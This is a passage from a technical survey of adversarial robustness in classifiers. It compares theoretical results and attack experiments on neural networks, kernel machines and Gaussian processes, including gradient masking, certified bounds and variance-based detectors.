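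Gradient flow thus learns an accurate classifier, even if the network has many more weights than training examples. But a perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flips the predicted class of a typical test input, whereas for another network with one hidden layer, this takes a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. As in the earlier theorem, one perturbation works for many inputs and many networks. Having enough parameters therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which only gives a minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit.

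Frei and colleagues argue that separated clusters are a natural test case, because no classifier can be robust if opposite classes nearly touch. The exact condition is strict, however:

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$. With ten exactly perpendicular centres and 150,528 inputs, it allows $\sigma$ to be at most about 0.08, while a typical coordinate of a centre has size 1. With MNIST's 784 inputs, the limit is 0.009. Images within a class vary far more than this. Raw photographs are also seldom close to perpendicular, because their pixel values are never negative. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the conclusion could hold more widely than the proof.

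Both theorems describe the direction that the weights approach as training continues indefinitely. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate to push the loss below $10^{-30}$, far lower than in ordinary training. *Feature Averaging* (2024) instead analyses gradient descent on clustered data after a finite time. It cites an earlier conjecture by Min and Vidal that the weights of hidden units converge to an average of cluster centres. The two-unit network in the table is an extreme case of this averaging, since each unit averages all the examples of one class.

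### Architecture, initialisation or training

A network's architecture and random weights are enough to produce adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham stress that this holds even for tasks that some other classifier solves robustly, so the data need not be the cause. Melamed and colleagues showed that the weakness can remain after training, in random weights that training never changes.

Under the assumptions in the theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues, the failure comes from how gradient training selects among the networks that fit the data. The theorems hold for any width and any starting weights, provided that training eventually fits every example, and the classes are far apart. A robust network with one hidden layer exists for the same data, so the architecture does not force the failure. An $L_2$ penalty on the weights made linear models more robust in earlier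 experiments, but it is unlikely to help here because it favors the same small norm that gradient training already favors.

This conclusion is strong, but the theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer. No comparable proof here shows that gradient training selects a non-robust deep network on realistic images. Unlike results in the NTK limit, the theorems do apply to networks that learn features.

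These theorems also do not cover attention, in which a network computes from each input how much weight each part of the input gives to the others. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses attention in a simplified image model, but under adversarial training. If the training perturbations are small compared with the signal in the data, they change the learned attention weights by only a bounded factor. If they are moderately large, the attention weights stay close to their uniform starting values.

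## Attack experiments on kernel machines

None of the theorems shows how easily an attacker can fool a kernel machine trained on real images, and experiments have led to conflicting conclusions. Researchers have called such models naturally immune (2014), found them non-robust in much the same ways as neural networks (2021), and found them more robust than neural networks (2026). Much of the conflict arises because the experiments used different attacks, length scales and definitions of "robust".

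### An RBF network with little confidence in its errors

As a contrast to models that are too linear, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network. A unit in such a network has a centre $\mu$ and computes

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\exp\!\big((x-\mu)^\top\beta\,(x-\mu)\big),$$

where the matrix $\beta$ makes the output fall as $x$ moves away from $\mu$. This is a Gaussian kernel with an adjustable notion of distance. Unlike a kernel machine, the network has learned centres instead of one for each training example.

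On MNIST, the one-step attack with a max-norm budget of 0.25 caused an error rate of 55.4% in the RBF network, 89.4% in a maxout network and 99.9% in a linear softmax classifier. The RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on clean images but 1.2% on the adversarial images it got wrong, while the maxout network's average confidence in its errors was 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the models on images of pure noise, counting any class probability above one half as an error. The maxout network erred on 98% of these images, the softmax classifier on 60% and the RBF network on none.

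They concluded that RBF networks are "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when they are fooled. This supports their view that linear behaviour produces confident errors far from the data. But an error rate of 55% means that robust accuracy is low, and low confidence helps only if someone checks it before acting on the answer. They did not report the network's clean error rate, so it is unclear how many of the errors the attack caused. The attack also was not designed to produce confident errors. Moving an image away from the centre of its own class lowers that class's score, but does not necessarily bring the image close to another class's centre.

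Goodfellow and colleagues noted that RBF units generalise poorly. They tried to build deeper networks with quadratic units that would both resist the attack and generalise well, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high training error.

### Enclosing the legitimate examples

In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) tried to make the kernel machines used to detect malware and spam more resistant to attack without needing more computation to train. They found that the choice of kernel was crucial, and that changing the kernel's parameters and penalising errors on one class more than errors on the other also helped. Both adjustments made the decision function enclose the legitimate training examples more tightly. Their tests on spam and malicious PDF files supported the analysis.

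A detector with a Gaussian kernel can enclose the legitimate files. Far from every training point, the kernel terms are close to zero, so the detector's output is close to its offset $b$. If $b$ is on the malicious side, the detector accepts only files near known legitimate ones, and an attacker has to make a malicious file resemble one of those. A linear detector accepts every file on one side of a flat boundary, however unlike the training data it is. Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), illustrates the tighter enclosure on two-dimensional data. It also measures how many malicious PDFs a detector still catches, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as the attacker changes more features.

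This protection works only against attacks that aim for the answer "legitimate". That suits a detector, whose attacker always has this aim, but an image classifier with ten classes has no class that is safe to assign by default. A tight enclosure may also reject unusual legitimate files.

### Narrow kernels and a better attack

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017), Yi Han and Benjamin Rubinstein studied the length scale systematically by training SVMs with Gaussian kernels of different widths and attacking them with plain gradient descent on the score. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted class within 30 steps. The table gives their results for telling 3s from 4s on MNIST, with their width parameter converted to the length scale $\ell$.

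| Length scale | Clean accuracy | 3s misclassified as 4s | 4s misclassified as 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 3.8 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

(The last model also had much stronger regularisation than the others, though Han and Rubinstein found that this mattered far less than the width.)

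The attack's success rate can change abruptly with the length scale. When 1s were altered to be classified as 2s, increasing the length scale from 2.0 to 2.2 raised the success rate from 36% to 90%. Han and Rubinstein call this a phase transition and report one in every dataset, although the change was more gradual for spam emails.

Thirty steps can change an image a great deal. When Han and Rubinstein also limited the change to 0.3 for each pixel and 0.05 on average, the attack fooled the classifier with the widest kernel in the table on only 35% of 3s and 44% of 4s. At a length scale of 2.0, it succeeded on 12.5% of 3s and 6% of 4s.

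They attributed the low success rates to flat regions. If support vectors of opposite classes lie further apart than the kernel reaches, the score in the gap between them is almost constant. Gradient descent stalls there or goes the wrong way, because moving away from one class may not lead towards the other. They showed this on a two-dimensional problem with two models that classified every test point correctly. Paths that reached the decision boundary in the smoother model either turned away from it in the other model or needed many more steps to reach it.

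Narrow kernels looked even better with ten classes. At a length scale of 3.2, the SVM had a clean accuracy of 87% and the attack succeeded on 92% of images. At a length scale of 1, clean accuracy rose to 95% and the attack's success rate fell to 24%.

Han and Rubinstein then built a stronger attack. If $f_1$ is the score of the predicted class and $f_2$ that of the runner-up, plain descent on $f_1$ can lower both scores without changing their order. The new attack lowers the ratio $f_1/f_2$ instead. Its gradient is

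$$\nabla\frac{f_1}{f_2}=\frac{f_1}{f_2}\left(\frac{\nabla f_1}{f_1}-\frac{\nabla f_2}{f_2}\right).$$

In a Gaussian kernel machine, a score and its gradient shrink by roughly the same exponential factor far from the data. Dividing one by the other cancels this factor, so the runner-up class still influences the direction even when its score is tiny.

The ratio attack succeeded on 100% of images against the SVMs with a length scale of 1, and did the same at every other kernel width that Han and Rubinstein tried, from a length scale of 7.1 down to 0.22. The successful perturbations averaged about six grey levels per pixel, slightly less than the same attack needed against linear SVMs. The apparent robustness of the ten-class models was therefore due to gradient masking.

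On USPS, another collection of digits, the ratio attack raised the success rate against one narrow kernel only from 38% to 71%, and it is unclear why. The runner-up's score, $f_2$, was always negative in this model, and Han and Rubinstein suggest that such models are more robust. But when $f_2$ is negative, lowering the ratio raises the correct class's score, so the attack itself may be at fault. Their targeted attacks on MNIST also suggest a problem with the attack. Few digits could be turned directly into a 0, whose score was also always negative, but changing the digit into a 6 first doubled the success rate.

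The ratio attack also does not work on two-class models, where $f_2=-f_1$ and the ratio is always −1. The abrupt transitions in the two-class experiments were therefore found using only plain gradient descent. Biggio and colleagues had already found in 2013 that such an attack stalls where the function is nearly flat, and that adding a term that pulls it towards examples of the other class helps.

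Han and Rubinstein also attacked an RBF network with 600 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images. Plain gradient descent fooled it on 80% of test images, so this kind of model is vulnerable to attacks that take more than the single step used in 2014.

### Two opposite verdicts

Wang reported in 2021 that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways, and concluded that a robust classifier requires explicit effort, either in choosing the model family or in optimising for robust accuracy.

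Yadav and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in November 2026. They say Wang tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels, but they themselves found that Laplacian kernels are robust, and that Gaussian kernels are too when properly tuned. By their account, this robustness took no explicit effort, because they tuned their models only for accuracy on clean data.

Their comparison is by far the largest. The main datasets are FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits), all with small grey-scale images in ten classes. They also ran smaller tests on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and three tables of non-image data.

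- **Kernel machines.** They trained kernel ridge regression, SVMs and kernel logistic regression, each with a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel.
- **Networks.** They trained fully connected networks with two to five layers, the small convolutional network LeNet-5, and a much larger one, WideResNet-28-10. They also trained adversarial versions of the first two.
- **Model selection.** For the tuned models they kept the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation data. For ridge regression, the length scales ranged from 0.05 to 6.
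- **Attacks.** They ran projected gradient descent with 100 steps and an adaptive version from AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, and reported the lower accuracy of the two. SPSA, which needs no gradients, served as a check for masking.

The table gives accuracy in per cent under gradient attacks with the stated max-norm budgets. None of these models had adversarial training.

| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
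|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 0.1 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 4.1 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 3.9 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 12.5 |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines are much more accurate than the networks under attack and almost as accurate on clean images. Laplacian ridge regression is within 0.3 points of LeNet on clean images and 39 points ahead at 8/255. On KMNIST, the ranking depends on the perturbation budget. Both networks are ahead of every kernel machine in the table at 8/255. Laplacian ridge regression overtakes LeNet only at 12/255, and it leads by 70% to 58% at 20/255.

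The most striking results are for KMNIST at 40/255, where Gaussian logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network and 12.5% for Gaussian ridge regression. Yadav and colleagues give the Gaussian SVM's accuracy as 16.2% in their discussion but 3.9% in their detailed results, both far below that of Gaussian logistic regression.

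Two facts qualify this comparison. On KMNIST, Yadav and colleagues trained the networks to resist attacks with a budget of 16/255, and 40/255 is two and a half times that budget. Kernel logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian version classified 87.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.5% for LeNet.

Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that makes each model misclassify an individual image. On 423 KMNIST images, the median perturbation was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks, so the advantage is not confined to a few unusually robust images. In tests on pairs of classes, the largest gap was between T-shirts and bags, where Gaussian logistic regression beat a fully connected network by 70 points at 20/255.

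### Harder images and tables

Kernel machines have a smaller advantage on CIFAR-10. Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under Euclidean attacks and better under max-norm attacks. These results contradict the paper's statement elsewhere that kernel machines were consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

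On SVHN, with all ten classes, Laplacian ridge regression and the fully connected network were about equally robust.

For the tabular datasets, Yadav and colleagues used an attack that respects constraints on the data, such as whole-number columns. They report that kernel machines were more robust than a fully connected network at detecting phishing websites and predicting responses to a bank's marketing, but less robust on Adult, a census dataset. The phishing result depends on which kernel machine is used. At the smallest attack budget, accuracy was 42% for a fully connected network, 31% for kernel ridge regression and 64% for a kernel machine with feature learning. On Adult, kernel ridge regression was 12 percentage points less accurate than the network even without an attack.

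### Feature learning makes a kernel machine more accurate and easier to fool

The kernel machine that did best on phishing websites is a recursive feature machine. It replaces the fixed kernel by

$$K_M(x,z)=K(\sqrt M x,\ \sqrt M z),$$

where the matrix $M$ rescales the input before the kernel measures distance. Training starts with the identity matrix, which gives an ordinary kernel machine. It then fits the coefficients, computes the gradient of the scores at every training point, and sets

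$$M\leftarrow\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

The update stretches the directions in which the scores change most and shrinks those that hardly affect them. Repeating the two steps gives the kernel machine a form of feature learning.

On SVHN, Yadav and colleagues compared a Gaussian kernel machine with the recursive machine built on it:

| Max-norm budget | Fixed Gaussian kernel | Recursive feature machine |
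|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Feature learning added 20 points of clean accuracy, but the recursive machine became less accurate than the fixed kernel once perturbations reached a size between 2/255 and 4/255. At 8/255 it kept about a quarter of its clean accuracy, while the fixed kernel kept more than half. For Laplacian kernels, further iterations also reduced robust accuracy. A likely reason is that the update magnifies changes in the directions that move the score, which are also the directions an attacker would choose.

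Yadav and colleagues describe recursive machines as nearly as robust as ordinary ones. The two were close on FashionMNIST, but ridge regression with a fixed kernel was clearly more robust on KMNIST and QMNIST.

### Gradient masking in Laplacian random features

A kernel machine compares each new input with every training point, which is slow on large datasets. Random features approximate the kernel by passing the input through many random waves and training a linear model on the results. The frequencies of the waves follow a normal distribution for the Gaussian kernel and a Cauchy distribution for the Laplacian kernel. The Cauchy distribution produces a few extremely high frequencies.

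The gradient attack greatly overestimated the robustness of the Laplacian version. Yadav and colleagues tested one such model on KMNIST with 50,000 features:

| Max-norm budget | Accuracy under gradient attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

High-frequency waves add steep ripples to the loss, so the gradient at a point reflects the slope of the nearest ripple instead of the broader trend. SPSA compares the loss at two points a short distance apart, which smooths out the finest ripples.

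The gradient attack was more reliable on Gaussian features, where SPSA never outperformed it. Models with more Gaussian features were also more robust. Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence against Hassani and Javanmard's result that adding random features can hurt robustness. But that theorem concerns adversarially trained regression on a linear target, so the two results do not directly conflict.

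### Adversarial training for kernel machines

Adversarial training is awkward for kernel machines, partly because it requires searching for a perturbation at every training point. The representer theorem also relies on fixed training points, and the perturbed images are not fixed.

One way to avoid both problems is to work in feature space, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for regression. In *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, Wu, Hu and Gu (2021) simplify the problem by relating perturbations of the input to perturbations in feature space. Each update uses a random sample of training points and of random features, so the method needs about as much computation as ordinary training by the same method. Wu, Hu and Gu prove that the algorithm converges and report robustness against several attacks. Yadav and colleagues object that protection in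 feature space is often too conservative.

Their own method stays in input space but replaces the search by a linear approximation. For two classes, a max-norm budget of $\varepsilon$ and the logistic loss $L$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L\big(y_i f(x_i)\big)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1\Big]+\frac\lambda2\|f\|^2.$$

For a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so this becomes an ordinary $L_1$ penalty outside the loss. For a kernel machine, it penalises steep slopes in the score at the training points. The solution is a weighted sum of kernel functions and their derivatives, so each training point can change the score's slope nearby as well as its value.

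The two-class problem is convex. With ten classes, a general solution has far too many coefficients, about 470 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Yadav and colleagues prove that a restricted form with about 48 million coefficients is enough for the linearised problem, but training is then no longer a convex problem. The method also needs a twice-differentiable kernel, which rules out the Laplacian kernel.

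Adversarial training made Gaussian logistic regression more robust, and the resulting model had the largest estimated distance to the decision boundary of all the models compared. But ten passes over the data took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds to train the ordinary version and 12 minutes to train a LeNet adversarially. The adversarially trained kernel machine classified 88.4% of clean KMNIST images correctly, against 95.5% for an ordinary LeNet. Because the approximation ignores curvature, it gives no guarantee at large perturbation budgets.

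### How strong were the attacks?

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they used attacks tuned for networks, which could overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses that gradient attacks handle well. Han and Rubinstein's experiments contradict this reasoning, because gradient descent missed three quarters of the adversarial examples even with the Gaussian kernel, which is as smooth as a kernel can be. Yadav and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that less smooth kernels are more robust, but do not mention the ratio attack that removed the effect. The attacks Yadav and colleagues used follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on differences between scores. Han and Rubinstein warned that attacks on the difference between two scores can fail in the same way as plain gradient descent.

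The main check for gradient masking was SPSA. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the kernel machines themselves do not mask their gradients, because SPSA was always weaker against them than the gradient attacks. But their version of SPSA was weak, since it averaged only 16 random estimates at each step, or 32 for logistic regression. In 784 dimensions, an average of 16 estimates typically lies about 82 degrees from the true gradient, which is only slightly better than a random direction. Against the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, accuracy was 59% under SPSA and 4% under the gradient attack. Such a weak attack can expose severe masking, as it did for Laplacian random features, but it cannot rule out a milder form.

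A comparison of the two attacks on FashionMNIST at 8/255 also gives some reason for doubt:

| Model | Accuracy under gradient attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | 50.7% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 72.3% | 78.5% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 66.3% | 78.6% |
| Laplacian SVM | 69.1% | 82.9% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 73.0% | 77.9% |

The two Gaussian models are almost equally robust under SPSA, and logistic regression has a large advantage only under the gradient attack. Among the Laplacian models, logistic regression has the highest accuracy under the gradient attack and the lowest under SPSA. Partial gradient masking would produce this pattern, although SPSA was also stronger against the logistic models because it used twice as many estimates.

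The published SPSA results for ordinary Gaussian logistic regression cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the source of the 73.4% figure. On KMNIST, at the same budget, the masked Laplacian features appeared to keep 71.2%, so the 73.4% figure should be checked with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it. It may still be correct, since SPSA found no masking in the same kind of model on the other two datasets or in its adversarially trained version on KMNIST.

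### Why shorter length scales might help

The results for different losses are hard to reconcile with the claim that kernel machines as a class are more robust. With the same Gaussian kernel and images, robust accuracy ranged from 73.4% for the logistic loss to 12.5% for the square loss. The kernel can matter just as much, since robust accuracy for logistic regression was only 12.5% with a Laplacian kernel. The training procedure may be part of the reason. Yadav and colleagues tuned a learning rate for logistic regression but a penalty for the other two losses, and a model that has not been trained until it fits every label can be smoother.

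Shorter length scales generally made Laplacian ridge regression more robust to strong attacks but often less accurate on clean inputs. The gain in robustness is puzzling because the RKHS-norm bound on changes in the score becomes looser as the length scale shrinks. The pattern was less regular for the Gaussian kernel. Less smooth kernels also tended to be more robust with the square loss.

For example, suppose a Gaussian kernel machine interpolates two training points of opposite classes that are 8 units apart. The input is 5 units from the point of its own class and 7 from the other. By symmetry, the decision boundary is the plane halfway between the training points for any length scale, so the input is 1.5 units from the boundary.

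| Length scale | True distance to the boundary | Distance guaranteed by the norm bound | Distance along the first gradient direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0000026 | 3.0 |

At the shorter length scale, the score at the input is tiny, so the norm bound guarantees almost nothing. The gradient also points almost directly away from the nearer training point instead of towards the boundary. A one-step attack with a Euclidean budget of 2 therefore fails, although it succeeds at the longer length scale with the same boundary. More steps can correct the direction, but only slowly while the nearer point dominates the gradient.

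So neither a looser bound nor a failed attack is enough to tell which model is more robust. With many training points, shrinking the length scale does change the boundary. A Gaussian machine that interpolates the training data then approaches a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may be hard to fool on simple, well-separated images. The experiments so far do not distinguish such robustness from masking.

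### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The simplest test would be to run the ratio attack, the other attacks in AutoAttack, and SPSA with many more estimates per step on the models of Yadav and colleagues. An attacker could also compute gradients on a copy of the machine that has a longer length scale, then try the resulting images on the original. If Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST fell from 73.4% to a level close to the other kernel machines, most of the evidence that it is exceptionally robust would be gone.

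If the figure survived, only a proof could confirm it. A simple certificate for two classes uses the fact that a perturbation of length at most $r$ can change the distance to each training point by at most $r$. If $d_i$ is the distance from $x$ to training point $i$, and $k$ gives the kernel value as a function of distance, then

$$f(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \sum_{\alpha_i>0}\alpha_i\,k(d_i+r)\;-\sum_{\alpha_i<0}|\alpha_i|\,k\big(\max(d_i-r,\,0)\big).$$

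An input in the positive class keeps its label as long as the right-hand side stays positive. In the example above, this bound guarantees a distance of 1 at both length scales, whereas the norm bound almost vanished at the shorter one. Computing it takes only one pass over the training points. But it assumes that a single perturbation can be the worst possible for every training point at once, so it could be very loose with tens of thousands of points. A max-norm budget of 40/255 also allows a Euclidean change of up to 4.4 on these images, which is a large distance to certify.

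Only the kernel machines need certificates, because the successful attacks on LeNet and WideResNet already prove that those networks fail at the stated budgets. Suppose a kernel machine has similar clean accuracy, and a certificate shows that it withstands every perturbation of the same size on more images than the networks classify correctly under attack. That would prove the kernel machine more robust than those networks on that dataset.

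## Attacks on Gaussian processes and certified bounds for them

A Gaussian process can have the same adversarial examples as kernel ridge regression, but it also gives each prediction a variance, which grows away from the training inputs. If adversarial examples lie far from the training inputs, a user could catch them by rejecting predictions with high variance. Researchers can also use the explicit formulas for the mean and variance to bound both over a whole region of inputs, and so prove that some inputs have no adversarial examples within a given distance.

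### When the variance exposes an attack

Suppose a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel and a noise variance of 0.1 is trained on two points on a line, one labelled +1 and the other −1. By symmetry, the class boundary lies halfway between them. An attacker who starts at one of the points has to move the input just past this boundary to change the predicted class.

| Distance between the points, in length scales | Variance at either point | Variance at the boundary |
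|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the two points are six length scales apart, the variance rises elevenfold on the way to the boundary, so any sensible cut-off detects the attack. When they are one length scale apart, it does not rise at all, because the variance does not depend on the labels and stays low between close points even if they belong to different classes.

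A short perturbation can never raise the variance by much. For a Gaussian kernel with a prior variance of 1,

$$\sqrt{v(x+\delta)}\;\le\;\sqrt{v(x)}+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\ell}.$$

With a length scale of 5, a max-norm perturbation of up to 8/255 to an MNIST image can raise the predictive standard deviation by at most 0.18. If the standard deviations for clean test images differ by more than that, a cut-off that accepts most clean images can miss many attacks.

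The direction of the move matters too. Suppose that the training inputs and the test input all lie in a flat subspace, and the attacker moves the test input a distance $t$ at right angles to it. Every squared distance to a training point then grows by $t^2$, so every kernel value shrinks by the same factor, and

$$m(x+\delta)=e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}\,m(x),\qquad v(x+\delta)=1-e^{-t^2/\ell^2}\big(1-v(x)\big).$$

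The mean keeps its sign however far the attacker moves the input, but a move of one length scale can raise the variance from, for example, 0.09 to 0.67. A variance detector would therefore react strongly to this move, even though it cannot change the predicted class. It would hardly react to a short move between neighbouring training points, which can change the class. This is an idealised case, because real images fit a flat subspace only approximately.

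In a two-class Gaussian process classifier, the variance also affects the class probability. With the probit link, the probability of the positive class is $\Phi\big(m/\sqrt{1+v}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $m$ is the mean and $v$ is the variance. At a mean of 1, raising the variance from 0.1 to 1 lowers this probability from 83% to 76%. A higher variance pulls the probability towards 50% but never past it, so an attacker only has to change the sign of the mean to change the predicted class.

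### One-step attacks and a simple detector

Grosse and colleagues used this fact in 2017 to derive attacks from the gradient of the mean alone. They tested Gaussian process classifiers on four two-class tasks: detecting malicious PDF files, detecting spam, and distinguishing the MNIST digits 3 from 8 and 1 from 9. One attack takes a single gradient-sign step. The other repeatedly changes the feature with the largest gradient until the prediction flips or it reaches a limit on the number of changes.

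Their detector rejected any input whose mean or variance fell outside a range meant to cover 95% of clean test inputs. The table shows how the classifier and the detector performed against the one-step attack on two of the tasks.

| Step size | Spam: accuracy | Spam: rejected | 1 versus 9: accuracy | 1 versus 9: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.7% | 8.1% | 99.6% | 8.9% |
| 0.01 | 60.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 4.2% |
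| 0.1 | 35.2% | 44.6% | 90.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 35.0% | 100% | 51.0% | 32.0% |
| 0.4 | 35.0% | 100% | 51.0% | 100% |

The detector works when the perturbations are large, but attacks can succeed with smaller ones. On spam, a step of 0.01 cuts accuracy by a third, and the detector rejects fewer of the altered emails than of the clean ones.

On the other two tasks, the detector rejected almost none of the strongly perturbed inputs. The classifier appeared robust on both, but the evidence for this is weak. On malware, its accuracy was still 94.6% at a step of 0.4, but about 92.5% of the files are harmless, so a classifier that calls every file harmless does nearly as well. On 3s and 8s, accuracy was still 94.4% at a step of 0.2, then fell to 50.4% at 0.4. The mean for clean digits had an average size of only about $10^{-8}$, which suggests that the score is flat, a problem that also hampers gradient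 attacks on kernel machines with short length scales.

Grosse and colleagues also tried adversarial examples made for neural networks with Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The detector rejected at most 0.2% of these. On spam, examples made for two of the networks lowered the Gaussian process classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 62% and 72%, but those made for a third did not lower it.

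The corresponding results on digits are harder to interpret. For one set of altered 3s and 8s, six models all had accuracies between 52.6% and 53.4%. This would happen if each model put nearly every image in the same class, so the changes may have been too large for the images to count as adversarial examples. The sizes of the changes made by this attack were published only for spam.

The study also used a Gaussian process latent variable model, which compresses each input to a few hidden coordinates that an SVM then classifies. Six coordinates were enough for every task except spam, which needed 32. The compression made the SVM harder to fool, but the variance was a poor indicator of attacks. On both digit tasks, it barely changed under any of them. The attacks were crafted on substitute models, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who can use the model's own gradients.

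### Attackers who also target the variance

A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, built the detector's criterion into the attack. Their attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad v(x+\delta)\le v(x),$$

where the confidence is the probability of the wrong class. The altered input must therefore look at least as familiar to the model as the original did.

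The attack was tested on Gaussian process classifiers, each trained on 750 examples, for five tasks: spam, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items. It changed the prediction every time, although the confidence was often about 0.948, just short of the target.

Keeping the variance low required almost no additional change to the inputs. On 1s and 9s, the average change per feature was 0.053 with or without the variance condition. On 3s and 8s it rose from 0.029 to 0.030, and on spam from 0.006 to 0.008. Only trousers and ankle boots required large changes, about ten times as large as those for sandals and sneakers. The tasks are small, but the results clearly show that an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it.

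Evidence also suggests that variance is less informative in deeper models. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, studied Gaussian processes with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. They let every pixel in one patch of an MNIST digit change by up to 0.15, then divided the highest variance in that region by the variance at the original image. The ratio grew as they increased the training set from 100 to 2,000 images, but fell quickly to a plateau as they added layers. They inferred that variance cut-offs work less well for more complex architectures. Even a high ratio would give limited assurance, because it describes only the image with the highest variance in the region, and an attacker can choose a different one.

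### What a different length scale changes

Even if the variance at a fixed length scale is no defence, shortening the length scale might help, because the variance then rises closer to the training data. *Killing four birds with one Gaussian process* tested this on eight two-class tasks, including malware, forged banknotes and house numbers. For each task, it compared two models with similar clean accuracy, one with a short length scale and one with a long one. It attacked both with adversarial examples made for neural networks, linear SVMs and a substitute Gaussian process.

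Neither short nor long length scales were safe, but short ones did better against one-step attacks and long ones did better against carefully optimised attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. (One figure caption reverses this comparison, but the text states it several times.) The pattern matches the experiments on SVMs, in which short length scales defeated simple gradient attacks but not better ones.

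The study also let the classifier abstain when its score was zero. This made no difference at the long length scale, where the score was almost never zero. At the short length scale, abstaining usually helped or did no harm under attack, but on one malware dataset it cut clean accuracy from 94% to 54%.

Such rejection limits generalisation. Suppose that a classifier labels only inputs within a radius $\rho$ of a training point, gives them that point's label, and rejects everything else. If $\rho$ is small enough that no input this close to a training point can belong to another class, nobody can fool the classifier. A Gaussian process behaves like this only if no input is similar to two training points at once. The kernel matrix is then the identity, so the training points carry no information about one another and the model does not generalise. To generalise, it has to label inputs farther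 from the training points, which makes adversarial examples possible. This does not prove that they exist, because those labels may be correct.

The length scale also affects privacy. A short length scale usually made it easier for an attacker to tell from the model's outputs whether an example was in the training set, although the reverse was true for malware. With a long length scale, an attacker could estimate its value by training similar models and comparing outputs. Even when the attacker used different training data, the estimate for one model was 17.28, compared with a true value of 16. A defender who tunes the length scale against one attack may therefore make another easier.

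### Networks with a Gaussian process as the last layer

A Gaussian process on raw pixels is much less accurate on complex images than a good network. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, combined the two by replacing a convolutional network's final linear classifier with a Gaussian process and training both parts together. To keep the computation manageable, the Gaussian process summarises the training set with about 100 learned points. On MNIST, the hybrid had a test error of 0.7%, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary network.

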